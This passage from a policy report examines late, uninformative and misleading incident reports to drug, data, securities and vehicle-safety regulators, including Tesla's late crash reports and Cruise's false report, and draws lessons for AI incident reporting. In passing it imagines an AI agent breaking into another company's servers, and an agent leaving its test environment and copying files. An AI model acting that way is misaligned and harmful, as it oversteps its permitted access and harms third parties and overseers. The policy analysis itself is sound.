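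Sponsors have little reason to hold back a doubtful report. An unnecessary one means some extra paperwork for them, and other people do most of the reading. If they omit a report that later proves important, they may face regulatory action and lawsuits. In the economic models, heavy penalties for lateness also encourage doubtful reports. Here, though, sponsors fear omitting a report, and a longer deadline wouldn't remove that fear.

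### What the FDA changed

The FDA had tried to reduce over-reporting before the audit. According to *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), the agency's earlier rules were vague about how likely it had to be that a drug had caused an event, so sponsors sent many reports without enough context to interpret them. In September 2010 the FDA issued a new rule, in which it defined a suspected reaction more clearly and told sponsors to look for patterns across patients.

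The number of urgent reports per drug application rose slightly after the rule. This before-and-after comparison is of a change in the threshold and definitions, rather than in the deadline. It also can't show whether the quality of reports improved, because the audit covered only reports from 2015.

The FDA then contacted sponsors individually and showed them examples of useless reports. Chuk said in 2017 that sponsors who had invested in following the 2010 rule had seen a "drastic reduction" in the number of reports they sent. She gave no figures, and those sponsors may have differed from the rest in other ways, but her account suggests that clear rules don't help much until companies build the expertise to apply them.

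More guidance followed in 2012, 2015 and 2021. The FDA finished the current version, which isn't binding, in December 2025, fifteen years after the rule. In its notice, the FDA (2025) says it revised the advice on pooled data so that sponsors less often have to reveal which patients are getting the drug. It also added advice for rare diseases and small research programmes, which may have too few patients to show a pattern.

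The FDA has also reduced the publication delay for marketed drugs by releasing new reports daily instead of quarterly, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. Outside researchers can therefore see a report up to three months sooner, a much larger gain than if companies reported within one day instead of 15.

### Whether short deadlines are to blame

None of the three main studies shows that a shorter deadline makes reports worse, because none compares reports before and after a deadline changed. Ma and colleagues measured every report against a 15-day limit, and Everhart and colleagues used a 30-day limit throughout. In the third study, the limits for trial reports stayed at 7 and 15 days while the FDA changed the definitions.

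Comparing the drug and device studies doesn't show whether shorter deadlines work better. Drug companies were late less often under a 15-day limit than device manufacturers were under a 30-day one, but the drug study covered only serious, unexpected reactions, while about two-thirds of the device reports were about malfunctions. The two studies also cover different years, companies and kinds of evidence.

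The cancer audit suggests that haste wasn't the main cause of over-reporting. A sponsor can check in minutes whether a drug's documents list a reaction, yet more than half of the reports described reactions that were already listed. Lack of time more plausibly explains why decisions were missing on whether the drug caused the reaction. But another month might not help a sponsor with one ambiguous case, because it would need data from more patients.

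A better study would follow companies through a change in the deadline while the threshold, trigger and form stayed the same, and compare them with similar companies whose deadline didn't change. Researchers could also compare initial reports with their follow-ups. If companies often corrected important facts after two weeks, that would be evidence that the first reports came too early. Ma et al. and Everhart et al. looked only at initial reports, so their figures don't show how often companies made such corrections.

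### What carries over to AI

Regulators can learn from drug reports that are individually weak because the reports share a format, concern a known product and describe many similar cases. Since 1 October 2026, the FDA has accepted individual case reports on marketed drugs only in a single international data format (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA sets October deadline for new safety reporting format*). The FDA's database held 32.8 million reports in March 2026, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*.

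Authorities that receive AI incident reports have much less information to work with than drug and device regulators. California and the EU ask for different information, and serious incidents with frontier models are still few. A tablet is the same in every pharmacy, but a developer can update a model overnight, and the same model may behave differently once a customer connects it to new tools. AI models also have no equivalent of a drug label that lists known reactions, so an official can't easily dismiss a report as a known problem.

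The share of cancer reports that were uninformative, 86%, is therefore a poor forecast for AI. Even in drug trials, some single cases are worth reporting. Chuk's examples include Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction strongly associated with drugs. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is closer to that example than to the lung cancer patient's pneumonia, because a break-in doesn't happen without an intruder and the logs may show what the agent did. A hiring tool that rejects one qualified applicant is closer to the pneumonia, since human recruiters make the same mistake.

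AI tools that count as medical devices already fall under the FDA's device rules. The agency had authorised 950 of them by August 2024, but it's unclear how well its database captures faults particular to AI, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). For example, a form designed for reporting a broken pump may not show that a tool misses slightly more blood clots than it should.

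The causes of over-reporting probably apply to AI developers too. They face vague thresholds, possible lawsuits and rules that differ between jurisdictions, and a new developer may have nobody experienced in judging incidents. Late reports may be concentrated in even fewer companies than in the device industry, since only a handful train frontier models. One company with a backlog could account for nearly all of a state's late reports in a given year.

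Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to require manufacturers to state when they learned of an event. California's form for AI incidents has no field for when the developer discovered the incident, so an auditor with only the form couldn't tell whether the report was late.

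## Records of data breaches and automated-vehicle crashes

Like drug and device makers, companies that report data breaches and vehicle crashes send late and uninformative reports. The breach records also include many reports from companies that didn't yet know whether they had to report, and the crash records include a report that arrived as required but misled the regulator. The crash reports concern an AI-driven product, and US companies have had to send them to the federal road-safety agency since 2021.

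### Breach notices in Europe

European data protection authorities receive more than 400 breach notices a day, or about 150,000 a year, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026). Each notice is normally due within 72 hours. The daily average was 363 a year earlier and 335 the year before that.

DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey January 2025* (2025) called the rise to 363 a levelling off and suggested that companies were becoming wary of reporting, because a notice can lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. The next year's rise of at least 10% doesn't fit that explanation very well, but it doesn't rule it out, because nobody knows how many breaches companies didn't report. If attacks grew by 30% and companies reported a smaller share of them, the total could still rise.

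The deadline and the threshold stayed the same throughout, so neither explains the increase. The totals also don't separate serious breaches, such as a stolen hospital database, from minor ones, such as a letter sent to the wrong address. European regulators supported the proposal to limit the reporting duty to high-risk breaches, so they apparently think they don't need some of the low-risk notices.

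### Public filings about cyber incidents

In the US, Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K is meant only for cyber incidents that a company has found to be material, but many early filers did not expressly identify a material impact. Debevoise (2024), a law firm that tracks the filings, found nine such companies in the first 100 days. They generally said that the incident had not materially affected their operations, and typically that they had not determined whether it was likely to affect their finances. Another company identified an effect on its results only in an amendment three weeks after its first filing. *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (IT Brew, 2025) reports that companies described a material impact for fewer than 10% of the incidents they disclosed in the rule's first year.

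Fear of missing the deadline doesn't fully explain this, since a company that was still undecided didn't have to file yet. It may have worried that the SEC would later call its indecision an unreasonable delay, or that the news would leak first. Debevoise mentions that companies might instead have been volunteering immaterial incidents or failing to answer the form's questions properly.

By 22 May 2024, 17 companies had made 26 filings under Item 1.05, including amendments, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Cyber Incidents* (2024). If each company had reported one incident, nine of the filings were amendments. An amendment may give investors little new information. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) finds that some amendments mainly describe how far the company's systems have recovered and typically conclude that there was no material impact, even when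 the company had used the form for material incidents.

On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, responded by asking companies to use a different part of the form, such as Item 8.01 for "other events", if an incident was immaterial or they hadn't yet decided whether it was material. According to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), SEC staff also sent comment letters to several companies that had filed under Item 1.05.

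Companies seem to have listened. Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* counted 24 companies that had used Item 1.05 by 5 December 2024. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Debevoise's tracker listed only 29 in May 2026, compared with 50 that had filed voluntarily under Item 8.01. If the two law firms counted in the same way, only five more companies used Item 1.05 in more than 17 months. For most of the incidents first reported voluntarily, companies never concluded that the incident was material.

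The SEC's staff therefore got companies to label doubtful reports rather than stop filing them. An investor can now tell from the item number whether a company has reached a conclusion about the incident. An authority for AI incidents could make the same distinction by using separate forms for suspected and confirmed incidents, which would add almost no burden for developers.

The content of the filings improved more slowly. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave little more than the bare minimum. According to Greenberg Traurig, recent filings give more detail about which systems and data an attack affected. The deadline stayed at four business days, so the improvement probably came from experience and letters from SEC staff.

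### Announcements on busy news days

A company that must tell the public about a breach can still choose which day to do so before the deadline. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (2022), Foerderer and Schuetz investigated whether companies choose days when the media are busy with other news. They studied US breach announcements from 2008 to 2018 and used the Wall Street Journal to measure how much news there was each day. Share prices fell on average after an announcement, but they fell less when it came on a heavy news day, according to a summary from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2022).

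The smaller fall shows that a company can gain from announcing bad news on a busy day. It doesn't by itself prove that companies choose such days deliberately, since investors would be just as distracted if the timing were accidental. Foerderer and Schuetz conclude that companies do choose them deliberately, and recommend giving them as little opportunity as possible to do so. Foerderer argues that a longer deadline gives a company more room to plan its announcement.

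A rough calculation shows how much a longer deadline increases a company's chance of having a busy news day on which to bury an announcement. Suppose that one working day in ten is busy enough, and that these days fall at random. Four working days then include at least one busy day about 34% of the time, while 21 working days, roughly a month, include one 89% of the time. The company also has to foresee the busy day, which is easier for a scheduled event such as an election than for an unexpected one such as an earthquake.

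This is an argument for short deadlines on public announcements, but only a weak one for short deadlines on confidential reports. A developer can meet California's deadline by reporting an AI incident to the state within 15 days, but the report stays confidential, so the developer can still choose the day the public learns of the incident.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. Automated driving systems, which include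 robotaxis, do all the driving under at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls the speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. A crash falls under the order if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 at first required companies to report a severe crash within one day of receiving notice of it and send an update on the tenth day. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) reports that a 2023 amendment gave them five days for less serious crashes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (NHTSA, 2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and dropped the one-day limit.

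| | 2021 order | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes | Within 1 day of notice, with an update on day 10 | Within 5 days of notice |
| Less severe crashes with automated driving systems | Monthly report | Monthly report, with an exemption for some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less |
| Updates | At set intervals | Only after materially new information |
| Crashes that involve several reporting companies | Each company reports | Usually one company reports |

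A crash is severe if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A crash involving an automated driving system is also severe if a vehicle needs towing. The $1,000 exemption mostly removes cases in which another driver bumped into a robotaxi. The company still has to report the crash if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

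The duty to report begins unusually early, because a company has notice when it receives information from any source, including a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. It must report even if it hasn't verified the facts or disagrees with them, but it can leave unknown fields open and correct them later. This definition of notice prevents most arguments about what "aware" means, and an auditor can look for the date on the complaint to see when the company had notice.

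NHTSA defends the lighter rules in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). After reading thousands of reports, the agency concluded that reports of "fender benders" seldom led to useful action. It estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, and that dropping some categories of paperwork saved 5,639 hours. It also declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to the burden. NHTSA will keep the order as it is for now and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

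Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new version leaves out crashes that companies used to report and does little about under-reporting. Because NHTSA changed the deadline, the threshold and the update rules on the same day, a simple comparison of reports from before and after June 2025 can't isolate the effect of the extra four days.

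### What the crash data can and cannot show

NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, and it has worked as one. In October 2024 the agency opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, after companies' reports under the order included four crashes in glare, dust or other conditions that reduce camera visibility. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. By the time NHTSA closed it in March 2026 and moved to a deeper analysis, the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

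The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, 212 days later. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The dates don't show when Tesla received notice of the crash, so they don't establish that it broke the deadline. If the timing of the update wasn't a coincidence, noticing the crash sooner could have brought the update forward by months.

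The data are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these travel. Suppose one robotaxi company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million. The second has the higher crash rate, 5 per million miles compared with 2, but the first would look worse to a reader who saw only the crash counts.

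Differences in monitoring distort the counts further. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash. Others send little or nothing, and the manufacturer learns of the crash only if the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. A manufacturer that monitors its cars closely will therefore report more crashes than one that doesn't, even if their cars are equally safe. The resulting bad publicity acts somewhat like the fines in Arlen's model, which make it costly for a company to monitor itself.

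Consumer Reports (2026) describes a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't designed that programme to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the investigators contacted it. Under the current limit, a company in Ford's position could report the first crash 19 days after it happened and the second after about 35 days, and still be on time.

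Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require manufacturers to find and report crashes if they can monitor their vehicles. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that it already covers information from any source. But that doesn't really answer the objection, since a company receives no notice from data it chose not to collect. After its first report, a company also has to pass on any further details it receives, but it doesn't have to look for them.

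Outsiders see less than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Without the narrative, a researcher may know that a car hit a cyclist at a junction in the rain but not which of them had stopped.

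The public files also give only the month and year of each date. A researcher can spot a January crash that the company reported in July, but if the crash and the report both fall in March, can't tell whether the company took two days or three weeks. Only NHTSA can check whether companies meet a five-day limit, and it still has to ask the companies when they received notice of a crash.

### Tesla's late crash reports

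In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" before the reports were submitted. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. According to the audit's opening document, NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

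The September letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists 123 suspect reports. For each, the agency asked when Tesla first received notice and why the report took so long. It also asked who found the crashes that Tesla said it had identified through an "Internal Data Process Review", and when the first employee heard of each. These questions distinguish delays in detecting crashes from delays in reporting them. If Tesla's systems failed to pick up a crash for six months, the company may have met its deadline. If the data reached Tesla and nobody processed them, whether it met the deadline depends on whether unread data count as notice. The order's wording, "information you have received", suggests that they do.

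NHTSA had also heard of crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might not have reported to the agency. In September it told Tesla to list them all. In a revised letter dated 10 October, NHTSA dropped that request and asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't confirm. It also asked why Tesla hadn't reported one crash that killed four people, and whether the company had finished searching its older data. The agency moved the deadline for Tesla's answers from 6 to 21 November.

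Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential permanently. According to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the marked material describes how the company identifies and investigates incidents and how it assesses its data sources. Tesla argued that publication would help competitors and could let "nefarious actors" smear its brand. The marked material probably includes most of what an outside auditor would need to judge the explanation about data collection.

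The audit doesn't appear to have led to a published conclusion or a penalty so far. Fines can be up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If NHTSA treated each of the 123 reports as one violation, fines at the full daily rate would grow by $3.4 million a day and reach the maximum in 41 days. But a daily fine deters late reporting only if the regulator can prove when the reporting period began, and most of that evidence is in Tesla's own systems.

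One of the 123 reports also appears in the investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. If Tesla did send it late, NHTSA had to wait for evidence on a defect it was trying to understand.

### Cruise's misleading report

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street against a red light, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres) (Local News Matters, *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car*, 2024).

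Cruise filed the crash report that the Standing General Order requires, but prosecutors said the report omitted that the robotaxi had moved a second time and dragged a person trapped under it, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The report therefore described only a crash that a human driver had caused and that the robotaxi may have had little chance to avoid. The omitted events revealed a fault in the robotaxi that could injure the next person trapped under one.

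An honest company might leave out such a fact because it doesn't know it yet, and the order allows for incomplete first reports. Cruise can't use that defence because it later admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

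California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence, and regulators in the state said the cars were a danger to the public. Cruise then suspended driverless operations across the country. A month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reports. The fines came later:

- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, as part of a consent order, for failing to fully report the crash (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*).
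- The Justice Department settled for a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024. Under a three-year agreement, it deferred the prosecution in return for Cruise's cooperation and annual reports.
- The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 to settle allegations that the company had covered up the incident.

The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, which is probably much less than Cruise lost by taking its cars off the road. Prosecutors credited the company for its timely internal investigation and its offer to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. This resembles the mixed system that Arlen and Kraakman recommend, in which companies that investigate themselves receive a lower penalty. But companies have less reason to file an honest first report if they can still earn the lower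 penalty after filing a false one.

The penalties were for what Cruise left out, not for when it reported. A study that compares reporting dates with a deadline, as the ones on drugs and devices do, could have counted Cruise's report as a success. Neither a shorter nor a longer deadline would have helped NHTSA, because Cruise would have left out the same information.

More specific questions might have helped. A company can more easily omit a fact from a narrative than falsely answer "no" when asked whether the vehicle moved after the first impact. An authority can also ask for the video and the vehicle's logs, or get a second account. The 2025 changes made second accounts rarer, because now usually only one company has to report each crash. A company with materially different information must still file its own report, but it may not know what the first report left out.

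California's form for AI incidents has the same weakness because it relies on a short, plain description. A developer could report within 15 days that an agent had left its test environment, but omit that the agent then copied another company's files. An official would need the agent's logs or a complaint from the other company to find the omission.

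## Personal liability for late reporting

The fines for Cruise's misleading crash report fell on the company. In other cases, US authorities have pursued the individuals who knew about a failure. News coverage and legal commentary often run together four different grounds for holding such a person liable:

- Missing a deadline: the person knew that a report was due and let the company send it late or not at all.
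- A false report: the person told an authority or investors something untrue about the failure.
- Concealment: the person took active steps to hide the failure.
- Holding a responsible post: the person was in charge of the area in which the company broke the law, whatever they knew about it.

The best-known case, that of Joe Sullivan at Uber, concerned concealment. Prosecutions for lateness are much rarer.

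### Concealment and false statements

Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over an earlier data breach. He gave a presentation to the FTC's staff and testified about how Uber encrypted its data. In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's systems by a route similar to the one used in the earlier breach and downloaded the unencrypted names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

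According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement, which Sullivan helped to draft, described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Sullivan later approved new statements to the FTC that the data were encrypted. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers hadn't downloaded anything. When the chief executive discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public, more than a year after it happened.

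A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony. The Justice Department defines misprision as knowing that someone has committed a federal felony and taking active steps to conceal it. In Sullivan's case, the felony was the hackers' break-in. Neither charge depended on a breach-reporting deadline.

Sullivan faced up to five years in prison for obstruction and three for misprision. Prosecutors asked for 15 months, but in May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Anderson (2024) reports in *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief* that the judge declined to jail him because the case was the first of its kind. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June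 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

Sullivan argued on appeal that withholding information isn't obstruction unless the person has a duty to disclose it. The Ninth Circuit left that question open. It held that the jury must also have found that he deliberately caused Uber to withhold the information, and Uber had a duty to disclose it. An employee with no personal duty to report can therefore commit a crime by making the company break its own duty. But obstruction also requires a pending federal proceeding and an improper purpose. A security chief who reports two days late because an investigation overran wouldn't normally meet that test.

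In October 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, over what the company had told investors. SolarWinds had suffered a major cyberattack in 2020. In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the claims. According to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), the judge let only a narrow set of fraud claims over certain cybersecurity disclosures proceed against Brown.

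The SEC dropped its remaining claims against SolarWinds and Brown on 20 November 2025 and can't bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion. No court therefore decided whether Brown had misled anyone, and the case provides little guidance on liability for a late report.

### Late and missing reports

The closest case to punishment for late reporting involved dehumidifiers that caught fire. US law requires companies that make, import or distribute consumer products to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission "immediately" about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The duty also applies to their directors, officers and agents, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. By September 2012, Simon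 Chu and Charley Loh, who ran the importer Gree USA, had received several reports of fires and knew they had to pass them on. They did not do so for at least six months and kept selling the dehumidifiers.

In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the commission. It acquitted them of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Both appealed, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). Because the men were also convicted of conspiracy, even this case wasn't only about late reporting.

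The law covers a director, officer or agent who "knowingly and willfully authorizes, orders, or performs" a violation, according to another law firm, Jones Day (2025). It therefore doesn't punish executives for honest mistakes about timing. Congress made prosecutions of executives possible in 2008, but the first conviction came 15 years later, and prosecution was unlikely until then.

Hisao Yabe's case was about follow-up reports. Yabe was the top regulatory official at Olympus Medical Systems, a Japanese maker of duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine. In early 2012 about 22 patients at a Dutch hospital caught an infection connected to one model. Olympus sent the FDA a first report. That summer Olympus received a report from an independent expert, who had found cracks and crevices in the tip that could harbour bacteria and were very hard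 to clean. The expert recommended investigating all such scopes immediately.

US rules required Olympus to send this new information to the FDA in a supplementary report, but it didn't. The Justice Department's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes* states that Yabe knew of this duty and was involved in the failure to meet it. FDA Law Blog's *Failure to File Adverse Event Reports Results in Criminal Pleas* (2018) interprets the case as one where he was still evaluating whether he had to report the information. If so, taking a long time to evaluate it did not protect him from criminal liability.

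Yabe pleaded guilty to distributing a misbranded device, a category that includes devices whose manufacturers haven't filed the required reports. He could have gone to prison for a year, but the judge gave him a year's probation and a $5,000 fine, according to Lexis Legal News (2019). Olympus paid $85 million. It also had to hire an independent expert to review its reporting and update the FDA and the Justice Department for three years, while its president and board certified their own reviews. Regulators probably learned more from these conditions than from Yabe's sentence.

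An authority with only Olympus's first report would have known about the infected patients but not about the crevices that could explain the infections. California's AI law lets developers amend a first report but doesn't require it, so a manager in Yabe's position wouldn't have broken that law by withholding the expert's findings.

### Liability that comes with the job

Yabe admitted that he knew about the missing report, but US food and drug law doesn't require prosecutors to prove knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over a rodent-infested warehouse, even though he had left the cleaning to his staff. The court held that an executive is liable if their position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and they failed to do so. An executive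 can argue in their defense that they were powerless to prevent it. This rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, applies mainly to food, drug and some other public welfare laws, so prosecutors can't apply it to every reporting law.

The table compares the five cases.

| Person | Main ground | Outcome for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Sullivan, Uber | Concealment | 3 years' probation, 200 hours' service, $50,000 fine |
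| Timothy Brown, SolarWinds | Allegedly misleading statements to investors | SEC dropped the case |
| Simon Chu and Charley Loh, Gree USA | Failure to report for at least six months, and conspiracy | 38 and 40 months in prison, fines of $5,000 and $12,000 |
| Hisao Yabe, Olympus | Missing follow-up report | 1 year's probation, $5,000 fine |
| John Park, Acme Markets | Responsible post | $250 fine |

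EU medicines law requires a company that sells a drug in the EU to have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance (drug safety monitoring) who lives and works in the EU. This person is responsible for setting up and maintaining the system that collects and reports adverse reactions. The company must give the authorities the person's name and contact details, so an inspector already knows whom to ask if a report is late. Whether the authorities can also punish the person depends on national law.

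Under Article 20 of the NIS2 directive, an organisation's management body must approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures, and its members can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. The reporting deadlines are in a different article, which Article 20 doesn't mention. Article 32 is broader, requiring member states to provide that the people who represent or control an essential entity (roughly, a large organisation in a critical sector) can be held liable for failing to ensure that it complies with the directive as a whole. A chief executive could therefore be liable for a late incident report, but the details depend on each country's law implementing the directive.

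### China's penalties for late reports

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, mention late reporting and individual penalties together. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an unofficial English version, gives deadlines far shorter than 72 hours. A network operator must report a major incident within one hour if it affects critical information infrastructure, and generally within four hours otherwise. Bodies under the central government have two hours. An operator that can't yet assess the cause or impact may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. A full analysis is due within 30 days after the incident is resolved.

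If a late, incomplete, false or misleading report causes significant harm, both the operator and the "responsible persons" face heavier penalties. The rules put an engineer who missed a four-hour deadline in the same category as a manager who lied, although authorities may well distinguish between them in practice. The rules also hold officials accountable if a government agency fails in its duties, which include passing serious reports up the hierarchy within an hour or less.

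Operators and individuals may get a lighter penalty or none if they took reasonable protective measures, followed the emergency plan, acted effectively to limit the harm, and reported the incident on time (DLA Piper, 2025). Prompt reporting alone therefore doesn't guarantee leniency. This design resembles the mixed system that Arlen and Kraakman recommend.

Separate amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for directly responsible individuals to 1 million yuan for violations with particularly serious consequences, according to Latham & Watkins. That fine covers breaches of security duties in general, so it doesn't show how much an individual would be fined for reporting an hour late.

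### Does the threat make people report?

The main argument for personal liability is that a company may gain from staying silent about a failure, as Gree USA did while it kept selling dehumidifiers, but the person who knows about the failure may not. A safety manager who could go to prison has a reason to insist on a report, and can tell the chief executive that the law requires one.

A hypothetical example shows how large the threat of punishment has to be. Suppose a head of safety thinks that insisting on a report carries a 20% chance of losing a job worth $1 million to her, an expected loss of $200,000. If silence carries a 5% chance of punishment, the punishment has to be worse for her than losing $4 million before reporting becomes the better choice. A $5,000 fine adds only $250 to the expected cost of silence, but prison or the end of her career might be enough.

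The required penalty falls quickly if other conditions change. If the chance of punishment were 40%, a penalty equivalent to her losing $500,000 would be enough. If a ban on retaliation cut her risk of losing the job from 20% to 2%, a $400,000 penalty would be enough even with a 5% chance of punishment. Protecting people who report may therefore achieve as much as making the penalty for not reporting much harsher.

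The prosecutions don't show whether personal liability prompts executives to report incidents. An executive who reports because she fears prosecution never becomes a defendant, so court records include only people the threat failed to deter. Sullivan's case is still informative because he was unusually well placed to understand the risk. As a federal prosecutor, he had signed a plea agreement in a hacking case that listed a five-year maximum sentence.

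Sullivan's earlier testimony may have made him less willing to disclose the breach. The Ninth Circuit notes that he and his team knew the news would "play very badly" after what Uber had told the FTC about encryption. A person who has already vouched for a system's safety has something to lose by reporting that it failed. An AI developer could reduce this problem by having someone who didn't approve the system's release decide whether to report an incident.

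The main argument against personal liability is that people can protect themselves in ways that leave the authority worse off. If the law punishes only knowing delay, a manager has a reason to keep doubtful cases from reaching her. She could also ask lawyers to decide what is reportable, then wait for their advice and follow it, even if it takes three weeks. US courts limit the first tactic by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove that the manager strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it.

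When liability comes with the post, a head of safety can be liable for a report she never saw, so she has less reason to stay ignorant and good reason to build a system that brings such reports to her. But she might also send the authority every doubtful case, since an unnecessary report does her little harm. Capable people might refuse the job, particularly if they would be responsible but unable to overrule the chief executive. Park's defence of powerlessness partly answers that objection, but it helps only after a prosecution has begun.

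There is more evidence that security chiefs worry about liability than that the worry changes their behaviour. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes a fear among industry leaders that the SEC would use honest internal risk assessments against the people who wrote them, and that security chiefs would stop documenting weaknesses. That would hurt auditors, who depend on those documents, but it is a prediction by people who wanted the SEC to lose.

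Surveys of security chiefs have a similar weakness. Security vendors run most of them and can use alarming answers to sell their products. The questions can also be ambiguous. Someone who reports pressure to keep a breach quiet may mean an order to break the law, or a lawyer's advice to say nothing publicly until the facts are clear. Even a precise question about fear doesn't measure how many reports arrived late.

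The evidence on defensive filing is a little stronger. Drug companies send the FDA many uninformative reports, partly because they worry about liability, though that liability falls mostly on the company rather than on individuals. DLA Piper thinks China's offer of leniency may encourage operators to report incidents too minor to require a report. If many do, officials who have very little time to assess each report will have more of them to read.

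Researchers could use the NIS2 directive to test whether personal liability affects how late firms report incidents. EU countries have put the directive into national law at different times and with different rules on managers' liability, so a study could compare how quickly similar firms reported before and after each change. However, the reporting rules often changed on the same day, which would make the effect of liability hard to isolate.

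Personal liability also affects what an investigator can learn after a report arrives. The person who signed it can explain who decided what and when. But if that person could be prosecuted, their lawyer may advise them to say nothing, and in the US they can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Engineers who used to discuss failures freely with a contracted evaluator may start referring every question to the legal department, and the evaluator can't compel them to talk.

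### Individuals under AI laws

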